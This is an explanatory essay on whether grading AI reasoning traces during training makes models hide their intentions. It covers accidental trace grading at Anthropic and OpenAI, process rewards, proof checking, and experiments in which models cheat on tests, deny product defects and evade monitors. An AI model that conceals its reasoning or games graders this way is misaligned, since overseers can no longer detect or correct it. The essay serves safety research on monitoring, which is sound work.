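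The researchers chose these two small tasks so that they would know what the model had to compute, but a developer training a large model often won't know this. A penalty for writing about cheating conflicts with the output reward only if cheating increases that reward, so the same penalty would be fairly harmless on tests without flaws. To tell whether the two conflict, the developer would have to know about flaws that nobody has found yet, and reading traces is one of the main ways to find them.

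The framework also assumes that the model initially writes down its important steps. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so they may more easily satisfy a conflicting reward by dropping the revealing part of the trace.

The framework does help with the awkward fact that developers already grade traces for readability. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward for R1 breaks a strict rule against grading traces, but under the framework it would count as independent, or nearly so, because a model can describe a plan to cheat as easily in plain English as in a mixture of English and Chinese. If switching languages helps the model reason, there is a slight conflict, which would fit the small loss in performance that DeepSeek reported. R1's safety grader, which read the trace as well as the answer, is more worrying because a model could score well by leaving a harmful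 intention out of the trace without giving it up.

Length penalties, which developers have a commercial reason to want, are harder to classify. A mild penalty that removes only repetition leaves the useful steps intact, but the coin task shows that a harsh one conflicts with the output reward, even though nobody wanted the model to hide anything. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a length penalty might make a model skip important steps.

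### Recommendations and exceptions

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding what to train and release, but they don't call for a ban on grading traces. If monitorability gets worse during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version of the model. They also ask developers who want to use an architecture without a readable trace to consider whether to go ahead, and to explain the decision in the system card if they release the model.

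They also say that developers might reasonably grade the trace if doing so made a model much better aligned and only slightly less monitorable. They warn that a firm commitment to preserve traces in their current form could hinder better safety methods.

This partly answers the objection that an ungraded trace keeps its errors. A process reward could correct errors like those that remained in Wen and colleagues' traces after nearly all the answers were right. Korbak and colleagues think such a reward might also make models reason more safely and help developers supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. By the framework's test, a grader that rewards valid steps should do much less damage than one that penalises alarming thoughts. But a grader that rewards steps because they look valid could still teach a model to write invalid steps that are convincing.

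The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, similarly recommends in an issue brief that developers avoid training traces to "look nice", all else equal, and prefer architectures that need written reasoning. It makes the same exception for process supervision, and accepts that future research might favour using it even if this makes models harder to monitor.

The Forum also declines to recommend that developers show raw traces to the public. Users could report problems, but a company whose model writes something offensive or legally risky in a visible trace has a reason to train it not to. Korbak and colleagues share this worry and make no recommendation either way. Hiding the trace removes some of the pressure to make it look acceptable, but outsiders then have to rely on the developer's account of what it contains, which matters more once developers start to make mistakes.

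### Traces graded by accident

Anthropic and OpenAI have both graded traces by accident, although a developer only has to withhold the trace from the grader to keep it out of the reward.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents in which graders saw reasoning traces during training at Anthropic. The first was during the training of Claude Opus 4, apparently because the company hadn't decided whether to avoid this. Later, a technical error let graders see fewer than one in 10,000 of Opus 4.6's traces, mostly near the end of training. A separate error exposed traces to graders in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. This error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. A commenter on the post quotes a statement that it was limited to computer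 use, office tasks and a small set of science and technical environments.

Redwood argues that someone could have caught the larger error by looking at exactly what the grader received in 100 random episodes. With an error rate of 8%, the chance that none of the 100 would show the error is about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error would have been harder to find, because 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including it. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the trace in a training episode, runs the grader again and checks whether the score changes. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

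In the same post, Redwood credited Anthropic with reporting the errors and noted that the company didn't rely much on monitoring traces to argue that its models were safe. It also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping traces out of the reward.

In its March 2026 announcement about controllability, OpenAI referred to its "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its leading reasoning models. A month later, it described the aim a little more loosely, as avoiding "strong" direct pressure. It then built a system to detect graded traces automatically, ran it on past training runs, and found that some had exposed traces to graders. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking.

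OpenAI investigated whether this had done any harm and concluded that it probably hadn't done much. It showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, which published an assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had three kinds of evidence:

- Graders that saw the trace gave much the same scores as graders that didn't. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see the trace and had slightly different instructions.
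- The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI graded traces on purpose. All but one of these experiments involved more graded samples than any of the released models had, and the grading didn't change the properties of the traces that OpenAI measured.

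Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer wrote that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining 20% is about effects too small or too specific for these measurements to detect. For example, if two graders that can't see the trace disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differ, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the trace changes 1% of the scores.

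The review also describes a hypothetical case that the measurements would miss. The grader with access to traces scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training outputs. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those traces, and the grader gave a worse score only then, this would affect 15 outputs in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times as large, which seems to be a slip.) If the training run used ten trillion tokens, as the review guesses, the affected outputs would contain about 150 million tokens. That could be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning such goals without changing its general monitorability score. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they thought this was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

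Redwood put the chance that grading had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or something similarly worrying at about 3%. Even if it had, a monitor would probably still catch the model if it tried to do something harmful, because its trace would probably reveal the attempt. But people would have lost an early sign that the model had goals it shouldn't have.

How reassuring this is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. Its staff added the most important missing details after the reviewer asked for them, but left some claims without published evidence. The reviewer said the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had chosen its evidence selectively. OpenAI did find the problem itself and disclose it, which is some reason to trust its account. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a comparable account of its own training, although many of its researchers co-wrote the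 paper by Korbak and colleagues.

OpenAI has since included this separation in its guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines state that automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning. They also recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their tests. The two recommendations are compatible if the grader judges the model's actions and the monitor reads its trace. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, includes "Prevent training on chain-of-thought" among the technical safeguards in its list of the main points. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI says it expects to revise them.

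### Pressure on a trace that no grader reads

Training on answers could change the trace even if no grader ever saw it, because the same weights produce both. Suppose a grader reads only final answers and penalises those that admit to taking a shortcut. Training then makes such admissions less likely in answers, and may make them less likely in the trace too. Researchers call this spillover. Redwood reports that researchers have observed it in experiments, and considers it quite plausible that spillover matters more for monitorability than the small amount of accidental grading of traces at OpenAI.

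Spillover might explain a difference between companies. In Redwood's post on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because of Anthropic's training. He thinks Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between the trace and the answer, and sometimes does its thinking in the answer, where graders can see it, so what it learns about answers carries over to traces. He doesn't attribute most of the difference to the accidents. The companies' training differs in so many other ways that his guess would be hard to confirm from outside.

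Korbak and colleagues describe two less direct ways the trace can affect the reward. People who see the trace while rating a model's answers may give lower ratings after reading something unpleasant in it. A reward model trained on those ratings can carry the preference into later training, even if it sees only answers.

The other route starts when developers read traces to find flaws in their tests, then repair those flaws before training the next model. They will find only the flaws that models write about, so after several rounds the remaining flaws are mostly ones that reward silent cheating. Training then favours models that don't mention their cheating, even though no grader has seen a trace. Developers can hardly avoid this completely, because repairing flaws is one of the best reasons to read traces.

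Models can also inherit poor traces. Redwood notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models to imitate the outputs of older ones. If an older model had learned to leave things out of its trace, the new model might learn to do the same, even if no one graded the new model's trace. A commenter on the review added that imitating honest traces could also be a problem, because the new model might learn that traces are supposed to look nice.

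Outcome rewards alone can shorten a trace when the model doesn't need it. Guan and colleagues followed two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1, and found that monitorability held up on average. But on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, the traces got shorter and harder to monitor. Financial Express reports that some of GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning tokens, in which case there is little point in leaving the trace out of the reward.

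For these reasons, Redwood thinks it would be a mistake for activists or company staff to focus too much on accidental grading of traces. That seems right as a warning against complacency, but direct grading is still worth preventing because developers can check for it and remove it more easily than other causes. A couple of person-weeks might be enough to keep traces away from the graders, whereas nobody knows how to completely stop training on answers from affecting traces.

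Developers can also measure monitorability and respond when it falls. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now evaluates it both during training and before release. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have also proposed shared limits on AI capabilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before exceeding a limit, and the criteria for the first limit would focus on monitorability.

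Such a rule would give companies a strong reason to protect their models' traces. It would also encourage them to keep whichever version of a model scored best on the monitorability tests, even though that version might only look more monitorable. This selection pressure would be much weaker than a penalty during training, because a developer chooses among a few versions of a model but grades millions of outputs during training. It would become a larger problem if developers kept adjusting their training until the score was high enough.

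## Can the reasoning be checked without spoiling it as evidence?

If a trace isn't graded, its mistakes also go uncorrected. Suppose a developer wants to prevent errors like the one in the trace that counted 1 as a prime and still reached 77. A grader could take off a point for every false step. The model could avoid the penalty by leaving 1 out of its list, which would make its reasoning sounder, or by reaching 77 in some other way and writing a correct list afterwards. The grader would give both traces full marks.

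Checking steps during training tends to make a trace sounder, but it also rewards the model for making the trace look good to the grader. How serious this conflict is depends on which text the grader reads and what the developer does with the grades.

### Grading every step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural language task. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter model and word problems from GSM8K. Among the questions the model answered correctly, they measured how often its trace still contained a wrong step. Human annotators marked the first step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution.

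The researchers trained two kinds of grader. After each step, the outcome-trained grader predicted whether the solution would end in the right answer, while the process-trained grader predicted whether the steps so far were correct. The process-trained grader learned from human labels on 1,560 solutions. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each question, and either a majority vote or a grader selected one.

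| How the model learned | What chose the solution | Right answers with a faulty trace (range) | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) | 23.5% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome-trained grader | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) | 16.6% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) | 22.3% |
| Imitation, then reward for right answers | Majority vote | 12.1% (4.6–19.6%) | 20.2% |
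| Imitation, then reward for right answers | Outcome-trained grader | 3.7% (0.5–6.9%) | 14.2% |
| Reward from the outcome-trained grader | Outcome-trained grader | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) | 13.8% |
| Imitation, then reward from the process-trained grader | Process-trained grader | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) | 12.9% |

The low end of each range counts only errors that both annotators found, and the high end counts errors that either one found. With ranges this wide, the differences between 3.7%, 3.8% and 5.5% mean little. The gap between 19.8% and 3.8% is more convincing because their ranges don't overlap. With a majority vote, rewarding right answers gave nearly the same share of wrong answers as imitating human solutions, so someone who looked only at answers would have missed most of the difference between the methods.

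The outcome-trained grader's predictions agreed better with the human labels for steps than with its training outcomes. This is probably because recognising a bad step is easier than predicting which bad steps will lead to the right answer by luck. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to this set of problems.

The table also suggests a way around the conflict. The model was trained the same way in the fourth and fifth rows, and the share of faulty traces fell from 12.1% to 3.7% only because a grader chose which solution to keep. Choosing among finished solutions doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't teach the model to please the grader. But a person who reads only the chosen trace sees the one the grader rated best out of 96. A monitor looking for bad intentions would do better to read all of them, or one picked at random.

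In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues scaled up human labelling of reasoning steps and used the resulting grader to choose among solutions. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the grader performed about 8% better than one trained on outcomes, but required significant human labour. *TextualVerifier* (2025) gives the grader's accuracy on MATH as 78.2%.

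Researchers have since looked for cheaper alternatives to human labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, a method that has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step might score 0.75. This method has the same weakness as outcome rewards, because a false step that rarely affects the answer will score well. *LeanPRM* instead takes its labels from the proof checker Lean and uses them to train a grader that reads ordinary language.

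DeepSeek tried process rewards while developing R1 but gave them up, and its paper gives three reasons. First, a single step in general reasoning is hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned grader is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up complicates the process.

These problems remain in 2026, though research has spread well beyond school mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026) grades the steps of laboratory protocols, and *PRO-Step* (2026) grades steps that combine reasoning with document searches. But *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that existing process graders typically fail on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than a general model told to criticise each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable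 Rewards* (2026) reports that a model can still game a learned step grader, as DeepSeek had feared.

### Making solutions easy to check

Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that a much weaker grader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics. They first trained a model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each question in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they became slower and less accurate.

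The game that they designed to prevent this has two players, a large prover and a small verifier. Each round goes like this:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives instructions to be either helpful or sneaky.
3. A helpful prover gets a high reward for a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and a sneaky prover for an incorrect solution that convinces it.
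4. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training for the next round, so it becomes harder to fool.

Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions, and the verifier scores them 3, 2, 0 and −1. The average is 1, so the first solution is 2 above average. It earns +2 if it is correct and −2 if it isn't. The last two solutions are below average and earn −1 each, even if they are correct. The prover therefore loses reward for correct solutions that the verifier can't follow.

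By the end, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the model's before training, and the prover had become much more accurate. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The relative size of the prover and verifier also mattered. The game worked with a verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size, but became unstable with one a tenth of that size. When the two were the same size, the verifier stopped getting harder to fool.

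This is good evidence that training against a small model can help people check a large one, at least on easy problems with known answers. But the verifier graded the chain of thought itself, so the method puts direct pressure on the trace. Kirchner and colleagues saw this as a limitation and suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn its reasoning into a well-written proof. They expected this to reduce accuracy less, and it would avoid training the first model to hide its intentions.

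### Grading only the finished proof

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did something close to this with a single model in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The model reasons first, then gives a final response containing a proof and an evaluation of that proof. The reward is based only on the final response.

The difficulty is to get a good grader, since ordinary-language proofs have no equivalent of an answer key. DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had a model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A proof got 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The grader then learned to write a list of faults and give a score, with this reward:

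> score reward = 1 − |grader's score − expert's score|

DeepSeek's first grader could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it had invented the faults it listed. DeepSeek therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. Experts supplied the training scores for both graders. After DeepSeek multiplied the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score, the average quality of the first grader's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced both quality figures, though, so they aren't an independent test.

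When DeepSeek first asked the proof-writing model to evaluate its own work, the model tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the grader could easily find flaws. The reward for the proof-writer therefore includes its honesty about the proof:

> reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × quality of the self-evaluation

The response also has to follow the required format. If the self-evaluation is otherwise of full quality, the formula gives these rewards:

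| Proof | Model's own score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete and rigorous | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor gaps | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |

A model that can't find a proof does better to admit it than to bluff. But outcome-only training on a numerical problem gives the model no reason to admit it doesn't know the answer, because "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong guess, and a guess might be right.

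As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the grader needed new labels. DeepSeek had the grader check each new proof several times and used the meta-verifier to confirm any faults. If enough checks with confirmed faults agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no check found a real fault, it got a score of 1. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that spot checks agreed well with expert judgment.

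In the strongest test, human experts marked the model's best proofs on competition problems. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computing, since the model started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

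A learned grader can still be wrong, and the risk is greater here because the grader and the proof-writer are successive versions of the same model and may overlook the same errors. The raw trace is under much less pressure than with process rewards, but a model trained to write rigorous proofs might start to make its private reasoning look more rigorous too. The self-evaluation also covers only the proof's mathematical faults, so it wouldn't reveal that the model had, say, found the proof in a leaked answer key.

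### Using a proof checker as the grader

Lean avoids the problem of a fallible grader. Someone states a theorem in Lean's formal language, the model writes a proof, and the training program gives a reward only if Lean accepts it. Nobody has to label individual steps, and a more persuasive style doesn't make a proof more likely to pass.

Writing such proofs is the hard part. Polu, Han and Sutskever, who built an early prover for Lean at OpenAI, compare the proofs that the checker accepts to assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. People and models usually write tactics instead, short commands that search for the low-level steps. A single tactic can prove that 19 × 31 = 589, but a proof in research mathematics may need thousands of lines.

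Progress has been fast. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO, though it needed intensive computation. Shao and colleagues report that Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems a year later. Lean now has a public leaderboard of hard theorems, most of which people have already proved in ordinary language. Axiom Math's Axiom Prover leads with 264 solved.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. Quartz reports that the company released a Lean proof of each one, none of which uses "sorry", the word that stands in for a missing proof in Lean. So readers didn't have to trust the model or OpenAI's graders about whether the formal statements were true.

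### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next large release was less thoroughly checked. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

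OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs that have no Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

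Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would help readers judge the unformalised results. Suppose a model solves 400 of 4,000 problems and writes a wrong proof for each of the rest. If the developer's checks let through just 1% of the wrong proofs, 36 of the 436 published results will be wrong, or about 8%. The more failures there are, the more reliable the checks have to be. This is much less of a concern with a proof checker, which accepts essentially no wrong proofs however many a model submits.

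Where a Lean proof exists, this is the closest thing yet to a proof-emitting oracle, though several of the oracle's limits remain.

A formal statement has to mean what people think it means. In September, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Even so, anyone who believed Lean had checked the paper's argument was mistaken.

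Readers also learn little from a checked proof about how or why the system produced it. OpenAI released reasoning summaries for only ten of the 372 families, and abridged them. Several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself, since those questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. According to Infobae, OpenAI didn't reply when Scientific American asked about this. The oracle's designers wanted to leave the system as little choice as possible, so letting it choose the questions would be a large departure from their aim.

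People also can't check a proof that is withheld from them. The oracle proposals raised the concern that a system might withhold proofs, but a company can do so too. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics, has a firm mathematical basis. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

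Training against Lean need not put direct pressure on the raw trace, because Lean checks only the formal proof. The model can search in any way, and a monitor can still read the trace. But this works only for questions that someone can state formally, and most of what people want a monitor to catch, such as sabotage or deception, can't be stated that way.

### Rewarding traces for being informative

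Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead rewarded the raw trace for carrying information about what the model does next. Yu and colleagues had already put their CIR and SR scores into the reward to make traces more useful. The newer method aims to make traces easier to monitor, and it doesn't need an answer key, a monitor or labels for good and bad behaviour.

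The model writes several traces and outputs for the same question. For each output, the method compares how likely the model was to write it after its own trace with how likely it would have been, on average, after all the traces in the group:

> reward = [ln P(output after its own trace) − ln (average P(output) after every trace in the group)] / length of the output

Suppose one of four traces leads to the one-token output "B". If the model gives "B" a probability of 0.9 after that trace and 0.1 after each of the others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the model gives "B" a probability of 0.9 after all four traces, the reward is 0, because the trace doesn't help predict the output. Averaged over many outputs, the reward estimates the mutual information between trace and output, which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for a reader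 who already knows the question.

Anwar and colleagues added two safeguards. They capped the reward so that the most informative quarter of the traces all got the same amount, which concentrated training on the least informative ones. They also penalised changes in what the model does after a given trace, because the model could otherwise earn the reward by inventing a code, such as opening with "Well" whenever it was about to cheat.

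They tried the method on three models whose traces had become worse in different ways. Two were versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The catch rate is the share of the remaining bad behaviour that the monitor flagged.

| Model | Cause of the damage | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | A penalty on length | Monitorability had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 | Recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the savings in length |
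| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | A reward for passing visible tests while evading a monitor | Cheated in 86.3% of outputs; monitor caught 1.4% | Cheated in 26.6%; monitor caught 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Documents that taught it to hide product defects and described a monitor | Denied defects in 55.6% of cases; monitor caught 39.5% | Denied them in 24.5%; monitor caught 93.1% |

In the coding experiment, the share of outputs in which the model cheated and the monitor missed it fell from about 85% to about 17%. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats, but the model cheated far less often, and the share of real solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Training without the penalty raised the monitor's catch rate to 54.5%, but the monitor also flagged 20.1% of the outputs that weren't cheats, compared with 3.9% under the full method, and the model solved far fewer problems.

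The new traces seem to have caused most of this improvement. When Anwar and colleagues gave them to the old cheating model and let it write the code, it solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12% when it used its own traces. The model that wrote the new traces had learned to write ones that led to honest solutions, which is better than learning to disclose its cheating.

The result on compressed traces is less certain. A language model scored each trace for completeness and readability. Recovering 56% of the loss would put the score at about 3.66, but a table in the paper's appendix lists 3.465 for what appears to be the same model. The difference might come from a separate round of judging, but it is about as large as the whole gain. Recovery was also weaker on other questions, at 42% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and 24% on AIME problems.

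### Does this escape the objection to grading traces?

This method avoids part of the problem because its reward doesn't favour innocent traces. A trace containing "I'll fake the tests", followed by a fake solution, can score as well as an honest plan followed by honest code. By Google DeepMind's test, the reward shouldn't conflict with the rest of training, because a trace that truthfully describes the computation can also score highly. The model also gets no feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't learn which monitor to evade.

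But a trace can predict the output without giving the reason for it. A trace consisting only of "I'll answer B" predicts the answer "B" very well but omits the professor's remark that led the model to choose it. A trace could also describe a program line by line without mentioning that the program works only for the tested inputs. This may matter more for newer models that can settle on an answer without writing, since they could earn the reward by stating a decision they didn't reach in the trace.

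The penalty discourages the model from inventing a private code but doesn't rule one out, and a model might already have a code when this training starts. Anwar and colleagues accept that no training objective can guarantee a model won't hide things selectively. They tested whether the method made the compressed model better at following instructions about its trace. After adjusting for length, the controllability score went from 6.1% to between 6.0% and 7.0%, which isn't a clear change.

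All three models were deliberately damaged in the laboratory, and Anwar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger models, or whether its effects survive further training. They also applied it to models with undamaged traces. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting whether a response would be unsafe. On GPQA, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose only from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the margin of error. For now, the method looks more useful for repairing traces that training has damaged than for improving traces that nobody has graded.

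*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes three other ways to train for monitorability, which aim to make traces reveal outside influences such as hints. These methods come closer to addressing what the informativeness reward misses, but they also optimize the raw trace directly.

### The methods compared

| Method | What the check covers | What does the checking | When | Main cost | Pressure on the raw trace |
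| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process reward | Each step of the trace | A learned grader | Training | Labels for steps, and a grader that the model can game | Direct |
| Choosing among finished solutions | The trace and the answer | A learned grader | Use | Many solutions per question (96 for Uesato and colleagues) | None, but the reader sees the best-looking trace |
| Prover-verifier game (Kirchner and colleagues) | The written solution, which is also the trace | A small learned verifier | Training | Lower accuracy, and a need for known answers | Direct |
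| Graded proof (Shao and colleagues) | The finished proof and the model's evaluation of it | A learned grader, which a second grader checks | Training and use | Expert labels at first, then a lot of computing | Indirect, through spillover |
| Formal proof | Every step of the formal proof | A proof checker such as Lean | Training and use | Stating the question and writing the proof formally | Indirect, through spillover |
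| Informativeness reward (Anwar and colleagues) | How well the trace predicts the output | The model's own probabilities | Training | Longer traces, and scoring each output after every trace in its group | Direct, but with no reward for looking innocent |
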